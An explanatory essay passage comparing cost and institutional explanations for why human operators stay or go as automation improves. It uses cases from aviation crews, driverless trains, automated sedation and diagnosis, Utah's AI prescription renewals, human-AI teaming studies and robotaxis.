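Cost and institutional explanations are easier to tell apart for airliners and trains than for rovers or drones. Automation has handled much of the execution for decades, the fleets are large, and a law or labour agreement often sets the number of people on board. Sometimes the same machine ran under two sets of rules, or a rule changed but the machine didn't.

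### How the flight engineer left the cockpit

The third person in an airliner's cockpit was originally a mechanic. Pan American began carrying one on some aircraft in 1933 to make repairs in flight or at remote airfields, according to the history in McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf's *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (1981). In 1947, after several accidents with four-engined aircraft, federal officials held hearings on whether large airliners needed a third crew member. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union, wanted one because heavier traffic, constant radio calls and difficult navigation were tiring the pilots. The airlines replied that domestic flights no longer needed an engineer to repair the aircraft or watch the fuel.

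The union's side won, and from 1948 a federal rule required a flight engineer on every transport aircraft certified to take off at more than 80,000 pounds. By 1961 pilots and engineers were fighting over the third seat, and federal mediators gave it to the pilots. The job had become worth having for its own sake, much like the "warm body" role that Crootof and colleagues describe.

In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped requiring a flight engineer on newer aircraft above a certain weight and began setting the minimum crew by workload. That year it certified a new jet, the DC-9, for two pilots. Since the manufacturer already had a two-pilot jet ready, the old rule had probably been keeping some flight engineers employed.

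The Boeing 737 then came close to being a controlled experiment. The FAA certified it for two pilots in 1967, but a federal arbitration panel required three on United Airlines' 737s in 1970, for the length of the next union contract. Western, Wien and Frontier also accepted a third crew member. A year later an arbitrator let Aloha Airlines fly the same aircraft with two.

The arbitrators' reasons fit the reliability explanation. Aloha flew in good weather and light traffic, and in 1973 an arbitrator kept the third crew member at Wien because its operating conditions were more like United's. But Frontier's pilots gave up the position in a 1976 contract, and Wien's pilots accepted two-person crews in 1979, after a strike that began when the company cut the third job. Both changes came through labour agreements, and McLucas and colleagues don't mention any change in the aircraft or the weather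 that would explain them.

ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard*, by contrast, says that Boeing required the three-person crew, partly because of ALPA's policy. The union's policy is the more likely cause, because the 737 was certified for two pilots.

### What the third crew member added

The last big dispute was over the DC-9-80, a larger version of the DC-9, which the FAA certified for two pilots in August 1980. ALPA objected. President Reagan appointed a task force to review the decision after an agreement with the union averted a walkout on 2 March 1981, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. The task force's three members were a NASA pilot, an Air Force general and McLucas, who had once run the FAA. They had 120 days to decide whether two pilots were enough for the DC-9-80 and for new aircraft such as the Boeing 757 and 767.

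Most supporters of three-person crews argued that a third person gave an extra margin of safety when the workload peaked, automation failed, another aircraft came too close or a pilot fell ill. They didn't claim that aircraft with two pilots were unsafe, and ALPA conceded that the third person might become unnecessary if conditions improved. Taken at face value, these are reliability arguments, and McLucas and colleagues rejected the suggestion that the union cared only about jobs. They also noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

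The task force compiled the accidents involving scheduled US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. An accident was "crew-related" if investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| Measure | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
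| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant, and most of it came from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747. Two-person crews had lower crew-related rates per departure, while three-person crews had lower rates per hour because their aircraft flew longer routes. McLucas and colleagues gave more weight to departures, since most accidents happen near airports. They also compared 737s flown by two people with 737s flown by three, the fairest comparison available, and found no significant difference.

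Some of the other evidence favoured a third crew member. In reports that crews submitted voluntarily, two-person crews strayed from their assigned altitude significantly more often than three-person crews. When three-person crews reported a near-collision that they had noticed in time to avoid, the third person had seen the other aircraft first in 37% of cases, roughly the share we would expect if all three were equally good at spotting aircraft.

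Yet aircraft with three-person crews also had more reported near-collisions, about 25 per million departures compared with 15 for two-person crews. Because the reports were voluntary, it is unclear whether these aircraft had more close calls or the third person spotted some that two pilots would have missed.

The task force concluded unanimously that safety did not justify a third crew member. By then two-person jets had made more than 19 million departures. Accidents are rare, so the data could have failed to show a small benefit, but ALPA needed a benefit large enough to justify an extra salary on every flight.

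After the decision, the remaining third crew members soon left the newer jets. United received its first 737 in 1968 and flew the model with three people in the cockpit until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. Boeing had planned to equip the first 767s for three. About 30 767s had to be converted to two-person cockpits, according to FlightLogic's summary of a Leeham News article. If that is right, Boeing and its customers thought the savings were worth rebuilding new cockpits.

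Accounting for the flight engineer's removal therefore requires both the cost and the institutional explanation. Airlines wanted to save the salary, but a labour agreement made United pay it for 13 years on an aircraft certified for a crew of two.

### One pilot during the cruise

Manufacturers now want to let one pilot fly alone for part of the flight. European rules require two pilots on commercial flights by jets or by aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Between 2019 and 2022, Airbus and Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for approval to let one pilot leave the cockpit and rest during the cruise, Travel Tomorrow reports. Both pilots would still be at the controls for take-off and landing.

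The earlier argument that removing a pilot saves little per passenger is weaker on long flights. An airline needs four pilots when a flight lasts longer than one pilot's shift, according to Digi24's *Autoritatea de reglementare a UE dă înapoi în ce privește autorizarea zborurilor*, a Romanian report based on one by Politico. If a pilot costs $200 an hour and two pilots resting in turn can do the work of four on a 12-hour flight with 300 passengers, the airline would save $4,800, or $16 a passenger. An airline with 100 aircraft that each make one such flight a day would save about $175 million a year.

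Those savings also depend on the legal limits on pilots' flying hours. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), who studied the idea for EASA in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, expected no economic benefit because they assumed that these limits would stay the same. Airlines would still have to pay for new automation, procedures and training. They would save money only if Europe allowed a lone pilot in the cockpit and also let pilots work longer shifts.

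The study drew on earlier research, industry interviews, a survey of pilots and experiments in Airbus simulators. In the experiments, one pilot was away for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and hear a briefing. Current practice allows a pilot to nap for at most 45 minutes while the other flies.

Rutten and colleagues found that the second pilot's hardest role to replace was observing the other pilot. In a 1971 experiment with simulated illness, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors can detect some of the signs, but no single instrument detects them all, and pilots may refuse the more intrusive ones. Software that looks for unusual inputs helps little during cruise, when a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for a long time. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but that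 would be too slow, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

Fatigue makes this worse. In one experiment, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was resting, and several of the pilots left at the controls believed they had briefly fallen asleep. A resting pilot can stay groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, and some of the pilots thought it unrealistic to expect a captain to wait out a fixed recovery time during an emergency. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness to put on a mask, and the resting pilot would have to wake up first.

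Pilots flying alone rated the workload of a normal cruise as no more than comfortably busy, but a complicated system failure could raise it sharply. One pilot, dealing with a medical emergency in the cabin, chose an unsuitable airport to divert to and noticed the mistake only after the other pilot came back. The lone pilot also has to stay strapped in, but healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours on average.

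Some results were more favourable. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as without one, although the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started. The experiments also involved few pilots. The manufacturers hadn't given the researchers details of the systems meant to support a lone pilot, so the tests didn't cover the aircraft that Airbus and Dassault hope to sell.

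EASA concluded in June 2025 that, with today's cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot was as safe as two, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025). The study did not find that single-pilot cruising is dangerous. The agency wants more research and new technology before it recommends any change.

In January 2025, before the final report appeared, EASA postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030, as Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, and narrowed its next study to advanced "smart" cockpits. Digi24 links this caution to a change of leadership. Patrick Ky, who ran the agency for ten years, openly supported single-pilot operations, while Florian Guillermet, who took over in April 2024, has been more conservative. The research and the change of director both led toward caution, and it is hard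 to say which mattered more.

Manufacturers and unions disagree about the purpose of the change. Airbus says it would let crews organise their time in the cockpit better. ALPA says it is meant only to cut costs. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, has cited the EASA study in a paper to the UN's aviation agency and doubts that the risks could ever become tolerable.

Both sides can draw on a recent survey of European pilots. AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* reports that 76.8% of the 7,200 respondents said they had briefly fallen asleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. Tired pilots might welcome a proper rest on long flights, but a pilot who nods off today normally has someone in the next seat. The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group that campaigns on fatigue, published the survey, and tired pilots may have been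 more likely to answer it.

This dispute differs from the one in 1981 in two ways. Removing the third crew member left two pilots who could watch each other, while a lone pilot has nobody to notice an illness or a mistake. The 1981 task force also had a record of millions of flights with two-person crews, because the FAA had allowed them since 1965. No comparable record exists for large airliners with one pilot, and airlines can't build one until a regulator allows such flights. Equal safety is therefore harder to prove than it was for the DC-9-80, even if the machine is good enough.

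### An aircraft that lands itself

Small aircraft can already land themselves in an emergency. On 20 December 2025, a twin-engined Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet with two pilots and no passengers on board. The Garmin Autoland system activated by itself, took control and landed the aircraft near Denver without injuring anyone, according to Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*. King Air Magazine quotes Garmin confirming that this was the system's first use in a real emergency. The aircraft dated from 1984 and had received the system in February 2025, so this kind of automation can be added to an older aircraft.

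Both pilots were conscious. After some confusion, they decided to let Autoland continue and watched it land the plane, which put them on the loop. The FAA said the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025).

The system still leaves some work to people on the ground. It announces by radio where it is going but can't discuss the plan with controllers, so they have to keep other aircraft out of its way. They can do that for one aircraft in trouble but, as Mindell points out, not for every arrival at a busy airport.

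A similar system in an airliner would help if a lone pilot collapsed. It would help less with the problem that most troubled Rutten and colleagues, a pilot who is still awake and pressing buttons but no longer thinking clearly. Bad judgment is harder for a sensor to detect than a loss of cabin pressure.

### Metros with and without drivers

A metro train is easier to automate than an airliner because it runs on its own track and can usually stop when something goes wrong. Kobe in Japan opened an urban line without drivers in 1981, Lille in France followed in 1983, and dozens of cities now have one. On a fully unattended line, software starts and stops the trains and operates the doors. Staff in a control room watch the whole line, and other staff go out to trains that get stuck.

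Automation is cheapest on a new line. The builder has to buy signals, trains and platforms anyway, so automation adds only the difference in cost between a driverless design and a conventional one. Paris's Line 14, for example, was new when it opened without drivers in 1998. Converting an old line means replacing equipment that already works, often while the line is carrying passengers.

Paris also converted Line 1, which dates from 1900, to driverless operation. The operator, RATP, installed platform doors and new automatic trains, and by the end of 2012 the line no longer needed drivers. RATP moved the drivers to other work instead of dismissing them. Strong unions and a century-old tunnel therefore don't rule out conversion, at least where the employer has other jobs to offer.

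The London Underground has kept its drivers despite political pressure to remove them. Boris Johnson promised driverless trains within a decade when he ran for mayor in 2012, and as prime minister in 2020 he wanted them to be a condition of funding for Transport for London (TfL), according to The Independent. Transport Network's *Driverless London Underground offers 'poor value for money'* reports that a leaked TfL document put the capital cost of fully automating the network at more than £7 billion. Lower running costs and extra revenue would offset only about a fifth of this, leaving a net cost of £5.6 billion.

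The same document found that driverless trains were "reasonable value for money" as part of a wider upgrade of a line and its trains. That fits Paris, where conversion came with a new fleet. But TfL thought projects to carry more passengers should come first, according to AOL's *Driverless Tube trains would cost £7 billion, claims leaked doc* (2020).

The drivers' union, Aslef, called the plan a "politically-driven fantasy". Its organiser, Finn Brennan, argued mainly from TfL's own figures that there was no economic case for it. The argument was strong, although unions do not usually defend their members' jobs by citing the cost of replacing them.

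TfL had its own reasons to dislike the plan, since conversion could have meant a long dispute with Aslef, and its internal document was not an independent appraisal. The government still required TfL to produce a business case for the Waterloo & City and Piccadilly lines. The business case also found high costs and little benefit, according to *TfL Abandons Plans For Driverless Tube Trains*, a Slashdot repost from the transport blog ianVisits. TfL has since dropped the investigation. Mayor Sadiq Khan said that driverless trains would cost billions of pounds on each line, as Cunningham (2024) reported in *TfL has officially axed plans for driverless tube trains in London*.

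London is some of the best evidence for the cost explanation, because the drivers stayed even though a government that controlled the funding wanted to remove them. Union resistance alone can't explain this, since ministers were willing to confront the union. Rules may still have contributed by making a line without drivers more expensive, for example if they require new ways for passengers to leave a train stopped in a narrow tunnel.

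### Rio Tinto's ore trains

In a public metro, the costs and benefits of automation are divided among passengers, taxpayers, staff and politicians. By contrast, Rio Tinto is the sole owner of its iron-ore railway in Western Australia, controls the mines, track and trains, and employs the staff. The company made its first delivery by driverless train in July 2018, after Australia's rail safety regulator approved the system. The project cost about US$940 million.

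The drivers' pay alone would be a poor reason to spend that much. If the system replaced 300 drivers who each cost $200,000 a year, it would save $60 million a year, and the company would need almost 16 years to get its money back, not counting interest and running costs.

A driverless train also doesn't have to stop to change drivers on a long journey, so the same track and trains can carry more ore. If a company ships 300 million tonnes a year at a profit of $30 a tonne, carrying 1% more would add $90 million a year in profit. In this invented example, the extra ore is worth more than all the drivers' wages. The simple break-even condition leaves this gain out because it includes only the cost of each hour's work, not how much work the machine does.

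Staff still oversee Rio Tinto's trains from an operations centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. They monitor the trains, direct traffic and respond to faults, while other workers maintain the track and make repairs. Rio Tinto owns the whole railway and had good reason to cut costs, but it kept the monitoring staff. Their pay is small compared with the cost of a blocked line, so cost alone can explain why the company keeps them.

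### What each change waited for

In each of these cases, whoever removed the operator expected to gain from it. Rio Tinto wanted to run trains faster and spend less on wages, and American airlines had wanted smaller crews since the 1940s. London's train drivers stayed, despite government pressure to remove them, because there was no such gain.

Rules and contracts explain much of the timing. The same aircraft, the Boeing 737, flew with a larger crew under stricter labour agreements, and the extra crew member left once the agreements changed, as the institutional explanation predicts. It is less clear that the rules were an independent cause, because airlines spent years trying to change them to save the wages. Even so, the rules delayed that saving by 13 years, which kept the third crew member at United working for much of a career.

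A rule also keeps the second pilot in the cockpit, but EASA says it is keeping the rule because nothing available replaces what that pilot does. Unlike the flight engineer, the second pilot still does a job that researchers can describe and that current equipment does worse. If manufacturers build a cockpit that can detect a sick or confused pilot within 90 seconds and check the pilot's decisions as well as a colleague would, EASA's reason will no longer hold. Whether European regulators then drop the rule will test the institutional explanation better than anything has so far.

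## Medicine: machines licensed to act alone, and what the clinician adds

European regulators require a second airline pilot because no available equipment does that pilot's job. Sedasys, a machine licensed in the United States, did part of an anaesthetist's job and cost less than the anaesthetist, but its maker withdrew it after about 17 months.

### The machine that cost less than the anaesthetist

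Sedasys gave propofol, a fast-acting sedative, to patients having a colonoscopy or an upper endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera down the throat. The drug's US label restricts its use to people trained in general anaesthesia, so clinics using it normally brought in an anaesthetist or a nurse anaesthetist. With Sedasys, the doctor's own team could give it.

The *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medical devices, describes how the machine worked. Someone on the team entered a dose rate, and the machine delivered a starting dose over three minutes, then continued at the entered rate. It measured oxygen, heart rate, breathing and blood pressure, and checked that the patient could still squeeze a handset when prompted. If the patient's oxygen began to fall, the machine paused the drug and restarted it at a lower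 rate. If the patient stopped breathing, the machine stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it.

Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per procedure, while an anaesthesia provider charged $600 to $2,000, according to Gapinski (2016). But the clinic that paid for the machine didn't save the anaesthetist's fee. Insurers typically paid the anaesthetist separately, and paid the doctor and the clinic a single sum that covered any sedation equipment and drugs. If a clinic had switched 2,000 procedures a year from anaesthetists to Sedasys, insurers would have saved at least $1.2 million, while the clinic would have spent $300,000 to $400,000 more, plus up to $200,000 for the machine.

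The break-even condition doesn't account for this because it assumes that whoever buys the machine also stops paying the specialist. Here the payment system made the anaesthetist free to the clinic and the machine expensive. An institution can therefore keep specialists in work even when no rule requires them.

However, many clinics had no anaesthetist to replace. According to the FDA, the standard method at the time was for a nurse to give older sedatives under the doctor's direction. In such a clinic, Sedasys added a cost without saving an anaesthetist's fee. Loma Linda University Medical Center in California first used the machine for every eligible colonoscopy patient, but found that it cost more per case and took longer to set up. The hospital then used it only for patients who were hard to sedate in the usual way.

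The trial behind the approval also compared Sedasys with the older sedatives. According to the review article *Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia*, adverse events affected 5.8% of patients sedated with Sedasys and 8.7% of those given the older sedatives, and oxygen levels fell less with Sedasys. These results don't show that the machine was as safe as an anaesthetist giving propofol.

### What the regulator and the profession wanted

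The FDA first rejected Sedasys and then approved it in May 2013, five years after granting it an expedited review. It allowed the machine only for light to moderate sedation during the two procedures, in adults who were healthy or had mild disease. Johnson & Johnson, the maker's parent company, estimated in *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System For Healthy Patients* (2013) that 15 million Americans were candidates for the procedures. An anaesthetist whom Gapinski interviewed called the limits "very, very restrictive", because many colonoscopy patients are too ill to qualify.

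An anaesthesia professional also had to be on site for emergencies. Most hospitals already have one, but a small endoscopy clinic might have had to hire one, which would have used up much of the saving.

The FDA imposed this rule because some patients in the trial had become more deeply sedated than intended, and nobody yet knew whether a new training course would prepare doctors and nurses to deal with that. It required Ethicon, the Johnson & Johnson company that made Sedasys, to run two studies, and good results could have ended the rule. The rule would have stayed if the study of 866 patients found a single confirmed failure to respond to an alarm, or if the study of 7,430 patients found two rescues by an anaesthesia professional. The reliability explanation therefore fits this rule. Ethicon withdrew the machine before it was settled whether the rule would stay.

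The American Society of Anesthesiologists opposed the device. *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists the society's objections, including a lack of safety data and the machine's inability to prevent or manage a loss of consciousness. *Case study*, a US government table of failed innovations from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, dates the launch to October 2014 and attributes the failure to a lack of demand, citing the society's opposition. Yet Jeffrey Apfelbaum, who chaired the society's committee on Sedasys, told Gapinski he was disappointed to see it go.

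Ethicon said in March 2016 that it was leaving the Sedasys business to concentrate on "high growth" investments, and denied that safety had played a part. It didn't publish sales figures, but an insider told the Wall Street Journal that interest had never met expectations. Johnson & Johnson was also cutting jobs in its device business. Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle, had used Sedasys in more than 8,000 procedures and wanted to keep it. A doctor there said the company had told the hospital that the decision was "driven purely by economics".

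Another explanation is the device's design. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, a review of sedative drugs and devices, says that Sedasys could lower the dose by itself but not raise it, worked too slowly for short procedures, and left doctors and patients dissatisfied because it couldn't provide deep sedation. The FDA's description supports the point about speed, since the team had to wait three minutes between increases in the infusion rate.

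Payment probably mattered most in clinics that used anaesthetists, while cost and design probably mattered most in clinics that didn't. Only four sites took part in the first rollout, so there is little evidence for either explanation. Loma Linda's head of gastroenterology thought more clinics might use the machine if Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid for anaesthesia separately from the procedure. Medicare didn't make that change in time to test his prediction.

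### Devices that give the diagnosis themselves

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, has lasted much longer. It tests for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year. The FDA authorised it in April 2018 to do this without a clinician interpreting the images. In the trial behind that decision, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The software detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the rest.

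Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, has dealt with both questions that troubled Sedasys's buyers. The company accepts liability for the software's errors, so the family doctor doesn't have to answer for a diagnosis that only a specialist could check. Since 2021 clinics have had a billing code for the automated test, and Medicare later set a national rate for it. A clinic therefore earns a fee each time it uses the software.

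Few clinics used automated retinal tests at first. Wu and colleagues (2023) searched a large database of US insurance claims and found about 15,000 for these tests up to June 2023, in a country where some 38 million people have diabetes. Use has probably grown since then, but the slow start suggests that rules and liability are not the only barriers. Each clinic also needs a camera, staff time and enough diabetic patients to cover the expense, which is the small-fleet problem again.

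European hospitals can buy ChestLink, software from the Lithuanian company Oxipit that reports some chest X-rays with no radiologist involved. It received European certification in 2022. The software issues a report only when it classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence, and sends the rest to a radiologist. Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested it on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, but could have reported only 28% of the normal ones alone. Those made up 7.8% of the total, so radiologists would still have read more than nine X-rays in ten.

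A clinic with healthier patients would save more of its radiologists' time. Liability is less clear than for the eye test, because European radiation law makes a medical practitioner responsible for each X-ray examination, including evaluating the result. Someone may therefore have to answer for a report that no radiologist has seen. European hospitals don't use a shared billing code for the software, so its use in 2026 is hard to count.

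Both devices do a narrow job and pass difficult cases to a specialist. This is safe because a patient can wait a few days for an appointment, much as a taxi can pull over. A sedated patient who stops breathing can't wait, which is one reason the FDA wanted an anaesthetist nearby.

### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah announced the first American programme in which software may renew prescriptions by itself. The software, from a company called Doctronic, covers about 190 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, but can't start new treatments or renew controlled substances. A patient answers questions online, and the software either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. State and federal law don't technically allow this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene, according to the Associated Press's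 *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Doctors still check the first prescriptions that AI renews in Utah, but two sources differ on how many. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, after which the software handles that class alone. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, gives the limit as the first 250 patients, which would be a much shorter trial.

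Utah has since released five months of results, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9% the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The software passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of them.

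In 1,000 cases, the software would have renewed about 65 prescriptions that a doctor wanted to look into first. It would also have sent doctors about 87 that they thought didn't need their review. The results don't show whether any of the 65 patients would have come to harm. Doctronic's own figure, a 99.2% match with doctors' treatment plans, came from 500 urgent care cases rather than prescription renewals.

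Doctronic has a financial reason to remove the doctors. It charges $4 per renewal, while a doctor spending two minutes on each case at $150 an hour would cost $5. The company has taken out malpractice insurance that holds the software to a doctor's standard. Even so, the Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello thinks the contract is unclear about who would be accountable if an error injured a patient.

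In April the state's medical licensing board asked for the programme to be suspended, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. It argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision because someone must consider side effects, the dose and whether the drug still works. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the board still wanted the pilot halted. The board's argument is about reliability, but the board also speaks for the profession whose work is at stake, as ALPA did in the dispute over flight engineers.

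### Whether people and machines do better together

Utah's doctors disagree with the software often enough to matter, but the last of the five tests is whether the person improves the outcome. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 comparisons in medicine and many other fields.

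On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever partner was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant loss. The combination outperformed the better partner by 0.46 when that partner was the person and fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI.

Two of the experiments show why. In one, people identified birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%, because people who knew birds could tell when to rely on the AI. In the other, where the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, because people who were barely better than chance couldn't tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

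Most of the comparisons involved choosing among fixed options, which is also what an overseer usually does. The pairs tended to do better in comparisons that involved creating something, such as text or images, but there were too few of these to be sure. Many participants were not specialists, and few experiments gave people training or time to learn the AI's weaknesses, so an experienced radiologist might do better.

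Trials with doctors have had mixed results. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose, half of them with access to GPT-4, an AI model released in 2023. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. But the researchers had written its instructions carefully and given it clear summaries, whereas in practice a doctor has to get the facts from the patient.

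MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, had more encouraging results for doctors who use AI. Two radiologists normally read each image. In the trial, software picked out the low-risk images, and only one radiologist read those. Among more than 105,000 women, radiologists using AI detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. This shows that the second reader added little to the low-risk images, but the trial didn't measure what the first reader added, because no group had AI alone.

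### How much of the outcome depends on the overseer

A doctor who usually agrees with the software may be contributing a great deal or nothing. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure this. If *Y* is the machine's classification and *X* is what the person then chooses, the person's share of responsibility is

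*H*(*X*|*Y*)/*H*(*X*)

*H*(*X*) is the entropy of the person's choice, which measures how hard the choice is to predict. *H*(*X*|*Y*) measures how hard it is to predict once we know the machine's recommendation. The share is 0 if the person always follows the machine, since the recommendation then fully predicts the choice, and 1 if knowing the recommendation doesn't help predict the choice at all.

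Douer and Meyer's example is a weapon that classifies each object as a target or a non-target and can't fire without an operator's approval. One object in five is a real target. Suppose the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, meaning that targets and non-targets differ by three standard deviations on its sensor but by only one in what the operator can see. The operator knows how good the machine is and weighs mistakes the way the machine's designers did.

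With these values, the equations imply that the machine would label about 2,030 of every 10,000 objects as targets, 271 of them wrongly. The operator would refuse to attack about 15 of the 2,030, sparing ten non-targets and letting five real targets go. The operator would also order about three attacks that the machine had advised against. The operator's share of responsibility comes to about 2%, although the weapon never fires without approval.

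Douer and Meyer's model leaves out time, so the share would be the same whether the weapon needed the operator's approval to fire or fired unless the operator objected. In practice, a tired or hurried operator is likely to let more attacks through with a veto.

Douer and Meyer (2019) later tested the model in two laboratory experiments, reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. The model's predictions correlated strongly with what participants did, except when people who were bad at the task had a much better machine to help them. These participants overruled the machine more than they should have, which may also explain the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found.

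The measure counts how much an operator influences outcomes, but not whether that influence is beneficial. An operator who tossed a coin before each attack would get a share of 100%. Utah's figures give the doctors a share of about 69% if their choice is defined as whether to renew at once. Their decisions changed many outcomes, but the share doesn't show whether patients were better off.

The operator's share also rises if the operator has different values. With the same large gap in ability, Douer and Meyer find that it reaches 40% to 50% when the operator's threshold for attacking is more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's. An army that wanted someone to refuse doubtful attacks could therefore get a real contribution from an operator who is much worse than the machine at identifying targets but much more reluctant to attack, though this operator would also refuse more legitimate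 targets.

### Rules that require an overseer

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks most rules requiring an overseer do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithms' advice. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. The policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer complaints about a bad algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, that official becomes a "moral crumple zone" and takes the blame.

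Michigan's fraud program is evidence for Green's view, since human reviewers let many of its wrong findings stand. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and then give evidence that its overseers can do their job, before the public or its representatives approve the system.

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that oversight can work if it is designed to. The overseer must meet four conditions: have the power to change what the system does, understand the system and the situation well enough, control their own attention and actions, and have the right intentions for the role. An exhausted doctor fails the third, and an official who only wants to clear a backlog fails the fourth.

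Despite their differences, both positions make oversight depend on evidence. The FDA's plan for Sedasys would have satisfied much of what each requires. The team could stop the drug, the monitors alerted them to possible problems, a course trained them to respond, and the studies would have counted every alarm they missed.

Design has limits, though. The weapon's operator has full power to refuse an attack and may have excellent intentions, but the machine's sensor is better. Training won't fix that unless it gives the operator information the machine lacks. Utah's doctors may have such information if they know the patient, but probably not if they see only what the software has collected.

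If an overseer adds little and the post is still compulsory, the reliability explanation fails for that post. The cost explanation may still hold, because a small contribution can be valuable. The operator who stopped only ten wrongful attacks out of 271 may have saved ten lives. But if the mistakes prevented are worth less than the overseer's pay, the post must persist because of the rule. That would support the institutional explanation, but it would give little reason to keep the rule unless the overseer serves a purpose other than accuracy, such as hearing a patient's objection.

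Where the overseer makes results worse, as in the hotel review experiment, the rule also causes more errors, and someone will eventually count them. Utah could be an early case. If the software passes its trial and the state removes the doctors, they were there to check a new machine. If the licensing board gets them reinstated even though the software makes fewer mistakes without them, reliability will no longer explain their presence.

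## Driverless taxis: no driver, but a remote staff

Thousands of taxis already carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Taxis are the hardest test for both explanations. A company saves a driver's entire wage on every car, so if the cost explanation is right, drivers will go once the software is good enough. Mindell predicted in 2015 that human operators would mostly stay in the car.

### Mindell's forecast and a reader's bet

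In IEEE Spectrum's *Why Fully Autonomous Robot Cars Hail From the 20th Century*, Mindell predicted that cars would drive themselves completely in "niche applications such as Disney World, college campuses, military bases" and centres for older people, where conditions are well controlled and change little. Elsewhere, he thought we would still want people there to reduce the risk to human life.

One of Hanson's readers on Overcoming Bias offered to bet against him, at 2-to-1 odds and for up to $100, that a "Level 4" car would reach mass production before 2030, meaning more than 10,000 vehicles a year. A Level 4 car needs no human driver, at least within a set area. Offering those odds makes sense only for someone at least two-thirds sure of winning. The reader's own estimate was that it would take four to ten years.

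Mindell's forecast about niches has failed, because Waymo's taxis now operate in San Francisco, where the streets are neither well controlled nor slow to change. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). It operates in 15 American markets and has reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). Bloomberg estimated that more than 1,200 of the cars were in the San Francisco area, where they covered over 860 square kilometres (reproduced in Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

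China has large fleets too. Pony.ai had 2,768 driverless taxis on 30 September and a connected service area of more than 1,000 square kilometres in Guangzhou, according to its stock exchange filing, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Its rival WeRide had over 1,800 vehicles by the end of July, and Baidu's Apollo Go was in 30 cities by October, according to Huxiu's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026).

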